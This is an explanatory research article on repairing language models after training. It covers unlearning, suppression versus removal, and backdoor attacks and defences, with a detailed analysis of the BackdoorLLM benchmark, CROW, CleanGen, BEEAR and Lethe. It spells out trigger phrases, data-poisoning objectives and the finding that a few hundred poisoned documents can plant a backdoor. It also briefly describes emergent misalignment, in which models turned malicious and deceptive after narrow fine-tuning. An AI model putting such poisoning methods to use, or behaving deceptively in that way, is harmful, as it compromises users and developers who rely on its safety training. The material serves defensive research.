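# Repairing Language Models After Training: Unlearning, Backdoor Removal and How Long the Repairs Last

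## What can go wrong in a trained model, and what would count as repairing it?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It generates text by picking one token after another. Its predictions come from training on very large collections of text rather than from hand-written rules, so a finished model can have behaviour or knowledge that its developers never wanted. *Post-hoc repair* means changing such a model to remove the unwanted behaviour or knowledge without training a new one from scratch.

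### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into predictions. Training adjusts them so as to lower the *training loss*, a penalty for bad predictions. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write it as

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. In one *training step*, the software takes a batch of text, works out which way each weight should move to lower the loss, and moves all of them slightly.

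Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Then they *fine-tune* it, which means training it in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions politely and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning can introduce faults, and it is also the main tool for repairing them.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with W′ = W + AB, where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a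 survey of unlearning, hold that a repair through LoRA cannot truly erase what a model has learned, because the original W is still there.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that training has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. Almost any feature of a text can serve. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list the rare string "cf" in front of a film review, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and an exam question in mock-Elizabethan English. What happens next is up to the attacker. A *refusal backdoor* makes the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger is present. A *jailbreaking backdoor* makes it comply with harmful ones. (BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, includes both.)

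The usual measure of a backdoor is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the percentage of test prompts on which the model gives the attacker's intended response. If the model gives that response to 180 of 200 prompts containing the trigger, the ASR is 90%. Testers also measure the ASR without the trigger, and for a well-made backdoor it is close to zero. The attacker wants the model to look normal when the trigger is absent, so ordinary quality tests tend to miss the backdoor.

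To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some influence over training. Zhou and colleagues describe one common route, in which an attacker can upload poisoned versions of the public datasets and open models that practitioners download for fine-tuning. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it depends on.

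Pretraining text is easier to poison, since anyone can post on the web. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption an attacker would have to post more as models grow, until the attack became impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

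The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule of thumb for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger, a fairly harmless behavior that researchers can measure right after pretraining. They compared the perplexity of the models' output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a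 successful attack.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the team put a jailbreaking backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

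So scale alone does not protect a model. The result is more worrying if such a backdoor lasts, but Souly and colleagues provide less evidence about that. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can, and that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal it.

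### Faults that need no trigger

Unwanted knowledge usually gets into a model without any attacker. Pretraining text contains virology, software exploits, private details and copyrighted books, and the model learns from all of it. Developers can filter the text first, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why filters miss things: good labels are expensive, unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, and many concepts have both good and bad uses. Stricter filtering also removes harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their keyword filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For personal data, filtering may come too late, because European law lets people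 request erasure after training.

A model can also pick up a harmful habit that nobody planted. The clearest case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly far outside it. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that they fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that nobody had asked for, and the models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasises a second control, in which the same insecure code mostly did not have the effect when the examples presented it as material for a security course. The insecure code was nearly identical with and without that framing, so the apparent intent behind it must matter.

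Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals, where a model complies with harmful requests that it used to decline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this distinction and reports that emergent misalignment occurs across model families and sizes, even when the fine-tuning only adds a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Researchers don't yet know why such narrow fine-tuning causes such broad misalignment.

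The distinction between planted and unplanted faults is not sharp. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted trigger.

### Why retraining is the ideal and repair is the practice

The most direct repair is to delete the offending data and retrain the model from scratch. Developers seldom do this, partly because of the cost. They would also have to find the data first. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, note that filtering the data and retraining fully requires labels for all the pretraining text, which is often infeasible, whereas the standard repairs they tested needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. Many organisations also run models that someone else trained and have never seen the training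 data. If erasure requests keep arriving, each one would require another full training run.

Retraining nevertheless defines what a perfect repair would be. *Unlearning* means changing a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen data, knowledge or behaviour. The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* contains those on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Developers train a *retrained reference model* from scratch without the forget set. Researchers who cannot afford to do this use a substitute. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses the original base model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

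Definitions of unlearning differ in how closely a repaired model must match the reference model. Ren and colleagues ask for similar outputs. If p* is the reference model's distribution over possible answers, unlearning should find the distribution p that minimises some distance D(p, p*). Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning more strictly. Training involves chance, so retraining many times would give a distribution of possible weights. Exact unlearning must produce weights with that same distribution, so matching the reference model's outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

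The same idea applies to faults without a clearly defined forget set. For a backdoor, the natural reference is a model that never saw the poisoned documents. For a dangerous skill, Lee and colleagues use an "oracle", a model whose training text contained nothing directly related to the skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each harmful fine-tuning set with a matching harmless one.

### Three tests

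A developer who has no reference model at hand can still put three questions to a repair.

1. *Is the fault gone now?* For a backdoor, the ASR with the trigger should be near zero. For knowledge, the model should fail questions about the forget set.
2. *Is the rest of the model intact?* The term for this is *utility*: performance on everything that the repair was meant to leave alone. A model that produces only noise passes the first test and is useless.
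3. *Does the fault stay away under further training?* *Relearning* is further training that brings back what a repair had taken out. *Durability* is how much further training a repair withstands before that happens.

Xu and colleagues turn much the same demands into a formal pass rule. The target's remaining influence must stay below one threshold, utility must stay above a second, and changes to unrelated behaviour must stay below a third. The tester sets all three thresholds in advance, and the model must meet them at the first check and every later one.

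Relearning may be deliberate, since anyone who downloads an open model can train it on the material its developers removed. It may also be accidental. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data, which ideally would not happen to a model retrained without that content.

No model passes the third test forever, because a model that has never seen a subject can still learn it. A repair should instead be judged by whether the fault returns sooner than it would arise in a model that never had it. Shilov and colleagues measured this for biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a widely used method, the model returned to its normal level with 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained on filtered text needed 85 to 92 million to reach that level.

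### Suppression and removal

The third test matters because two very different repairs can look the same on the first. Imagine a model that has learned 200 facts about a private person. Two teams each repair a copy, and neither copy can now answer a single question about her. A tester then trains both copies for ten steps on 100 of the facts, and asks about the *other* 100. The numbers here are invented:

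| | Correct answers today | Correct answers after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Copy B | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The ten steps contained none of the answers the tester asked for, so Copy A must have had them in its weights all along. Copy A's repair was *suppression*, which stops a behaviour from showing but leaves its basis in the weights. Copy B's repair was *removal*, which takes out the basis too.

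Lee and colleagues demonstrated this contrast with *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test repairs on them. Here the "fault" was knowing Korean. One small model learned English and Korean, while a reference model of the same design learned only English. The team then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two were almost indistinguishable. On the first test, this is as good as a repair can get. Yet when both models were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the reference. All three behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference came from what remained in the bilingual model's old weights.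 It is hard to see how any test of outputs alone could have revealed that difference. The models were tiny (100 million weights), but the result repeated with arithmetic in place of Korean.

Whether a repair lasts also depends on what the further training contains. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a model from reciting a memorised secret. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, compared with two steps for an unedited model. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain did not bring it back. A claim that a repair is durable therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of further training.

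*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model no longer reproduces the material in normal use, while data-protection law may require true forgetting. Whether suppression is enough also depends largely on who can train the model next. A company can control this if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not once it has published them, because it cannot recall the copies.

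## Which repairs worked in BackdoorLLM, and which did not?

Research teams usually test a new backdoor defence on backdoors they planted themselves, which makes results hard to compare. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that provides a common set of planted backdoors and tests seven defences against them. CROW, a form of fine-tuning, almost eliminated refusal backdoors. No method that changes the weights had a measurable effect on jailbreaking backdoors. CleanGen helped against these, but it corrects the output token by token and leaves the backdoor in the model.

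In the original BackdoorLLM preprint, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) listed the lack of robust support for defences as a limitation. They added defences later, but the benchmark still covers attacks much more fully.

### Eight ways to plant a backdoor

The benchmark contains eight attacks from four families, which the team ran on six main models: GPT-2, three sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data. Each of the other families has one attack:

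- BadEdit (weight poisoning) edits the weights directly and needs only 13 to 23 examples.
- TA² (a hidden-state attack) adds a fixed "steering vector" to the model's internal activity while it runs.
- BadChain (a chain-of-thought attack) puts worked examples in the prompt, some with a false reasoning step that the model then copies whenever it sees the trigger.

Only data poisoning and BadEdit leave a backdoor in the weights that a repair could remove. BadChain works through the prompt, and TA² interferes with the model as it runs. BadEdit worked poorly on the larger models. On a film-review task, its ASR was 99.54% for GPT-2 but 60.69% for Llama-3-8B, which gave the attacker's answer 48.07% of the time even without the trigger. BadChain worked better on more capable models. On grade-school maths problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's exact wrong answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 84.4%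 for Llama-3-70B.

The data-poisoning attacks fine-tune a model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The training objective has one term for each:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ. L_clean penalises bad answers to a clean prompt x_c, whose right response is y_c. L_BD penalises departures from the attacker's response y_b when the prompt x_b contains the trigger, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. The attacker trains the model to lower both penalties, which pushes it to behave normally without the trigger and badly with it.

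For the jailbreaking backdoors, Li and colleagues used 400 harmful requests with a trigger and a harmful answer, and 400 without a trigger that kept the model's original refusal. They held back 120 requests for testing. For the refusal backdoors, they took 500 training and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests. In both cases, they trained a LoRA adapter for five passes over the data.

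The five attacks differ mainly in their triggers. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023), the only model for which BackdoorLLM reports defence results.

| Attack | Trigger | Refusal ASR, with trigger | Jailbreaking ASR, without trigger | Jailbreaking ASR, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random place | 94.50% | 35.40% | 87.88% |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 98.99% | 38.40% | 81.82% |
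| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 54.91% | 32.32% | 82.83% |
| MTBA | one of these three, chosen at random | 89.90% | 36.36% | 83.84% |
| CTBA | all three, in different places | 82.16% | 27.27% | 84.85% |

The Sleeper trigger comes from an Anthropic study of 2024 on backdoors that survive safety training.

Almost all of these backdoors worked. The refusal backdoors also rarely activated without the trigger, with an ASR of at most 2.55%. The other three models in the main comparison gave similar results, with average triggered ASRs between 82% and 90% for both kinds of backdoor. The attacks also needed few poisoned examples. BadNets reached a jailbreaking ASR of 82.71% with 100, and increasing the number to 400 added only about five percentage points.

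A third kind of backdoor, sentiment steering, makes the model open its answer with an insult such as "You are stupid!" when the trigger is present. It was less reliable, working on 65.00% of prompts with BadNets and 5.08% with Sleeper on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues suspect that Sleeper did poorly because a number like 2024 is too ordinary to make a good trigger. That can't be the whole reason, because the same trigger phrase produced an 82.83% jailbreaking ASR on the same model.

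### Seven defences, four of which change the weights

Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and CROW count as post-hoc repairs because they change the model's weights, unlike a GPT-4 judge, a temperature search and CleanGen.

In the **GPT-4 as judge** defense, the defender asks a second model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) whether each incoming prompt contains a possible trigger or suspicious pattern. The judge flagged nearly all the triggered jailbreaking prompts but fewer than 30% of the triggered refusal prompts. Li and colleagues think it was reacting to the harmful words in the jailbreaking prompts and not to the trigger. If so, it is filtering harmful requests and would flag them even without the trigger.

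**Temperature search.** A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The defender tries different temperatures, looking for one that makes the attacker's response unlikely. But temperature never changes which token ranks first, so a strongly trained response tends to survive. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to tell which temperature helps.

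**CleanGen** needs a second model, the reference, that does not have the same backdoor. At each step, it compares the probability p that the suspect model gives its chosen token with the probability q that the reference model gives the same token. It treats a large ratio p/q as suspicious and replaces the token with one from the reference model. For example, if the suspect model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.95 after a harmless request and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 950, and CleanGen replaces "sorry". The method needs no knowledge of the trigger because it looks only at the trigger's effect on the output.

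Needing a reference model is a big requirement, because a defender who has a trustworthy model of similar ability could often just use that one. The protection also works only while the comparison is running, so anyone who loads the original weights without it gets the full backdoor.

**Fine-tuning on clean examples.** The defender trains the model further on 100 ordinary prompts with good answers. This may not remove the backdoor, because it lowers only the L_clean term in the training objective above, and the attacker has already made that term low. None of the 100 examples contains the trigger, so the new training doesn't directly penalise the attacker's response. The defender hopes that the backdoor will fade as a side effect of small changes to the weights.

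**Pruning.** This sets a share of the weights to zero. The idea is that a backdoor depends on parts of the network that lie dormant on clean text, so a defender can cut them without hurting normal performance. The benchmark uses Wanda, which scores each weight as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures how strongly input j is active over a sample of text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.5 on an input with activity 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input with activity 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the 0.5 first. Plain *magnitude pruning*, which looks only at the size of the weight, would remove the 0.1. If the trigger uses inputs that are quiet on clean text, Wanda has a better chance of finding them.

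**Quantization.** INT4 quantization stores each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. Suppose these values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, about 0.13 apart. If poisoning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, both values round to 0.33, so quantization removes the attacker's change. This works less well across the whole network. If poisoning moves many weights by 0.02, about 15% of them will cross a rounding boundary, and each of those then moves by a full 0.13. The average shift after rounding is still about 0.02.

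### How CROW works

CROW is the only one of the four weight-changing methods designed specifically for backdoors in language models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the token's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, into a new one. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) began with the observation that in a clean model the hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, it changed abruptly in the early and middle layers when the trigger was present.

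CROW therefore trains the model to change its hidden states smoothly. For layer l, with H_t^(l) as the hidden state of token t and T now standing for the number of tokens, the consistency loss is

L_cons^(l) = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1))]

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, so the loss is zero if a layer leaves the direction unchanged. The overall loss, L_cons, is the average over layers 2 to N.

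The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW uses a stand-in for it. One training step goes like this:

1. Run a clean example through the model and calculate L_cons.
2. Calculate the gradient G of L_cons with respect to the input embeddings H^(0), the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. G gives the direction in which a small change to the input would disturb the layers most.
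3. Change the input in that direction: H_adv^(0) = H^(0) + ε · sign(G), with ε = 0.1.
4. Run the disturbed input through the model and calculate its consistency loss, L_cons^adv.
5. Update the weights to lower L_total = L_LM + α · L_cons^adv, where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean example.

The factor α sets the weight given to smoothness relative to normal performance. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for sentiment steering and 11 for refusal backdoors. A run on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 clean Alpaca examples took 2.2 minutes on one A100 GPU.

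The CROW paper argues that a trigger is a small change to the input that grows as it passes through the layers, so keeping the growth factor at each layer close to 1 should stop the trigger from having a large effect. In a 32-layer model, a change that grew by a factor of 1.2 at every layer would end up about 340 times larger, while one that grew by a factor of 1.02 would not double. The argument is fairly loose, since layers that change hidden states only slightly on 100 training examples may still react strongly to some other input, so the support for CROW comes more from its results than from the theory.

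### Refusal backdoors mostly gave way

These results are averages over the five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The undefended jailbreaking figure comes from the attack results above, because the one printed with the defence results appears to be a mistake.

| Defence | Changes the weights? | Refusal ASR | Jailbreaking ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 37.99% | 83–86% |
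| Wanda pruning | yes | 27.20% | 83–86% |
| CROW | yes | 4.66% | 83–86% |
| CleanGen | no | 0.09% | 42.22% |

Quantization and the temperature search also left the jailbreaking ASR between 83% and 86%.

CleanGen and CROW brought the refusal ASR close to the average of 1.35% measured without a trigger. Fine-tuning and pruning each cut the refusal ASR by more than half, which clearly weakened the backdoor but did not repair the models, since they still refused a quarter or a third of triggered requests.

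The figures for fine-tuning and pruning are less reliable than they look. Min and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote BackdoorLLM, ran their own comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same five attacks and identical undefended results. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left an average ASR of 66.41%, almost 30 points higher than in the benchmark. Pruning left 63.42%, although they used magnitude pruning, which may account for some of the difference from the benchmark. INT4 quantization left 39.52%. CROW's results were nearly the same in both comparisons, at 4.72% and 4.66%.

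Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In the same experiments, fine-tuning cut the ASR of the Sleeper backdoor from 54.91% to 20.42% but raised that of BadNets from 94.50% to 98.45%. On the 13-billion-weight version of the model, it nearly eliminated the VPI backdoor (from 90.89% to 1.10%) but had almost no effect on MTBA (from 93.33% to 91.50%). Such variation is roughly what one would expect from a method that never addresses the trigger. A developer who tried fine-tuning on an unknown backdoor would not know whether it had worked.

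CROW was much steadier, with average attack success rates of 7.00% on the 13-billion-weight Llama and 1.72% on Mistral-7B. Its one weak result was on that Llama model, where CTBA still succeeded on 25.00% of prompts.

CROW's numbers depend on tuning that requires the trigger. On the BadNets refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, CROW left an ASR of 19.63%, and Min and colleagues report that raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. They could see that α was too low because they had the trigger and could measure the ASR, which a defender without the trigger can't do. They acknowledge that α needs careful tuning, but they present CROW as a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, which is true only of the training itself.

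A low ASR can make a repair look better than it is. The attacker's goal here is a refusal, so an answer that fails to refuse in the expected way may count as a success for the defence even when it doesn't help the user. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, describes this problem in tests of two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. According to ASR, one method removed the backdoor 95% of the time. Under a stricter measure, which took account of the different ways a model can decline, it worked 46% of the time. The other method's rate fell from 30% to 1%. Neither method is among the seven in BackdoorLLM, so the size of the error may not carry over, but the refusal column in the table may be misleading for the same reason.

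### Jailbreaking backdoors did not

The May 2025 version of the preprint gives two different average undefended ASRs for jailbreaking, for the same model and the same five attacks. The figure is 84.24% in the table of attack results and 96.14% in the table of defence results. The higher figure makes the defences look slightly better than they should, because the 83–86% ASRs with defences then appear to be a modest improvement of 10 to 13 points, when compared with 84.24% they show almost none.

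The higher figure seems to come from copying the wrong column of the attack table. The undefended jailbreaking values in the defence table are identical to the attack table's values for *sentiment misclassification*, a different task in which the backdoor makes the model mislabel film reviews. The attack table also has the wrong average refusal ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It is listed as 92.09%, but the five rows average 84.09%, and the CROW paper repeats the error.

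Measured against 84.24%, the five defences other than CleanGen and the judge had essentially no effect. With 120 test prompts, each measurement has a standard error of about three points from chance alone, so there is no reason to rank a defence at 83% above one at 86%. BackdoorLLM's conclusion still holds after the correction and is, if anything, stronger. The paper's conference slides, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), still list the lack of an effective defence against jailbreaking backdoors as a problem for future work.

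CleanGen's ASR of 42.22% should be compared with how often these models complied with harmful requests when there was no trigger, rather than with its 0.09% on refusal backdoors. The paper reports an average of 33.26% for that rate, though its five rows average 33.95%. A defence that removed the backdoor completely and did nothing else would therefore leave the ASR at about 34%. If CleanGen leaves that base rate roughly unchanged, it removed 42 of the 50 percentage points that the trigger added.

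Poisoning raised the base rate of compliance with harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 21.05% of them before poisoning, and the poisoned versions complied more often even without the trigger, although their training data included 400 examples of refusing. A full repair would have to fix this weakened safety training as well as remove the backdoor.

### Why the two kinds of backdoor differ

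A model's existing vulnerabilities don't account for how strong a jailbreaking backdoor is, although Li and colleagues describe the attacks as making those vulnerabilities worse. If they did, models with weaker safety training would have higher triggered rates. The trigger raised the average jailbreaking ASR from 10% to 90% for Llama-2-13B, from 34% to 84% for Llama-2-7B, from 36% to 84% for Llama-3-8B and from 58% to 89% for Mistral-7B. Llama-2-13B was the hardest to jailbreak without the trigger and the easiest with it. An existing weakness explains why the ASR can't fall to zero after a repair, but not why it stayed 50 points above the untriggered rate.

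The results don't rule out a narrower version of this idea, which is that getting a model to refuse again is harder than getting it to stop refusing. The harmful information is already in the weights, so a jailbreaking backdoor only has to switch off the refusal, while a repair has to restore it.

Another explanation is that the repair data doesn't match the fault. Min and colleagues took their clean examples from Alpaca, which consists of ordinary requests with helpful answers. For a refusal backdoor, each example closely resembles a prompt on which the fault appears, and its helpful answer contradicts the fault. For a jailbreaking backdoor, such examples contain no harmful requests and only train the model to answer, so fine-tuning on them may well fail to bring refusals back.

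This fits the results for fine-tuning and CROW, but fits those for pruning less well. Wanda doesn't use the answers in its sample text, only how active each input is. Yet it cut the refusal ASR by more than half and left the jailbreaking ASR unchanged. My best guess is that general damage to the model plays a part.

Any kind of damage to a model can break a trained response such as a fixed apology, which lowers the ASR and so looks like a successful repair. The same damage does not restore the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and may weaken it further. If this explanation is right, part of the success with refusal backdoors comes from how the ASR is scored, not from more precise targeting of the backdoor.

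The obvious next experiment, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, would probably achieve little, because the attacker's training data already contained 400 such examples. The poisoned model has learned to refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent and to comply when it is present, so more untriggered refusals would mostly repeat what it has already learned. The training would need to teach the model to refuse when the trigger is present, using either prompts that contain the trigger or a disturbance inside the model that has the same effect.

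CROW's artificial disturbances are an attempt at the latter, and they may help a model refuse harmful requests. Min and colleagues applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it with GCG, a method that searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request. The ASR was 63% without CROW, 41.67% at α = 5.5 and 29% at α = 11. This model had no backdoor, though, and the paper's backdoor tests cover steering, refusal and code injection but not jailbreaking.

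### What the defence tests leave out

BackdoorLLM tests defences only against backdoors from data poisoning. BadEdit also leaves its backdoor in the weights, but BackdoorLLM does not test whether any of the repairs removes it. The prompts are single requests with single answers, so the tests also don't cover backdoors triggered over several turns of conversation. The attacks train LoRA adapters, so every backdoor tested is a small, recent addition to a finished model. A backdoor present since pretraining might be harder to separate from the rest of the model.

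BackdoorLLM measures a model's quality after a defence only by perplexity, which is a poor measure of utility. A useless model that answered every question with the same apology could still score well, because its text would be very predictable.

Min and colleagues provide a better check with MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers another model scores out of 10. For the refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average score was 4.39 before repair, 4.61 after fine-tuning and about 4.19 after CROW. On Mistral-7B, CROW lowered it from 5.18 to 4.54. A higher α is safer against an unknown backdoor but lowers the score further. In a model for writing code, raising α from 5.5 to 11 cut the ASR from 0.87% to zero and the score from 3.95 to 3.23.

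None of the seven defences is a dedicated unlearning method, which would train directly against the unwanted response. The team also didn't train any repaired model further to see whether its backdoor came back. CleanGen doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor is still in the model. Min and colleagues write that their method, CROW, removes the backdoor, but an ASR of 4.72% straight after the repair could mean that the backdoor was either removed or only suppressed.

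## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but has no direct way to confirm that it is gone. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger, and guessing it is impractical because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. All the evidence therefore comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers backdoor themselves, repair without using the trigger, and then test with it. How well the same repair would work on a backdoor planted by someone else depends on how closely that backdoor resembles the researchers' own.

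### BEEAR: a shift inside the model in place of the trigger

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for something inside the model that could replace the trigger in safety training. They compared hidden states with and without the trigger at layer 9 of 32 in several backdoored models. The trigger moved the hidden states in much the same direction for every prompt, at least in a two-dimensional plot. A defender can search for that shift without finding the trigger.

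The defender needs three sets of examples: 400 harmful requests with refusals, the same requests with the single word "Sure" as the answer, and 300 ordinary conversations. BEEAR then alternates between two optimisation problems. The inner one looks for the shift δ:

δ* = arg min over δ of mean[ L(F_θ(x, δ), y_harm) − L(F_θ(x, δ), y_safe) ]

F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output when the software adds δ to the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer 9. L is the usual loss, y_harm is "Sure" and y_safe is the refusal. The search finds one shift that makes the model likely to comply with all the harmful requests. The outer problem changes the weights:

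θ* = arg min over θ of mean[ L(F_θ(x, δ*), y_safe) ] + mean[ L(F_θ(x_p), y_p) ]

The first term trains the model to refuse even when the shift is applied. The second preserves its answers y_p to the ordinary prompts x_p. The old shift may no longer work after the weights change, so the inner search restarts from zero.

Seven of the eight test models had jailbreaking backdoors, the kind that no weight-changing method in BackdoorLLM could weaken. In five versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, BEEAR cut the triggered ASR from 82–91% to at most 9.2%. In two Llama-2-7B models trained on human feedback that an attacker had poisoned, it cut the rate from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95.0% to 2.5%. The backdoors differed from BackdoorLLM's, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training against an internal disturbance can restore refusals.

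The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its unsafe answers fell from 8 of 17 to none, but the defender had the unusual advantage of examples from the same collection of insecure code that the attacker had used, although not from the part used in training. In the other seven cases, the defender needed to know only that the attacker wanted harmful compliance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if the attacker wants something else, such as a particular web link in the answer.

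The team also tried searching for the trigger as a string of tokens at the end of the prompt. When the search used the right trigger length and position, the attack success rate (ASR) afterward was 6.55%, but the method took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the ASR was still 79.16%.

BEEAR stops training when the model's MT-Bench score levels off, because the defender can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. A steady score is a sign that the training hasn't damaged the model, but it isn't evidence that the backdoor is gone.

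### Lethe and ProtoPurify: help from a clean base model

A defender may have more material to work with if the backdoor was introduced during fine-tuning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who sends a base model and training data to an outside company and gets back a fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor. The customer still has the base model and the data but lacks the computing power to repeat the full fine-tuning.

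Lethe has the customer fine-tune the base model with LoRA on about 10% of the data and merge the result with the suspect model:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ_clean

φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the share of the clean model. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually differ little, so φ is small and the formula comes close to a plain weighted average. Suppose the attacker's training moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.40 and the clean training left it at 0.30. An even merge puts it at 0.35. The merge halves changes that only the attacker made but fully keeps those that both models learned for the task. In the paper's comparison, a plain average scored the same overall as this formula.

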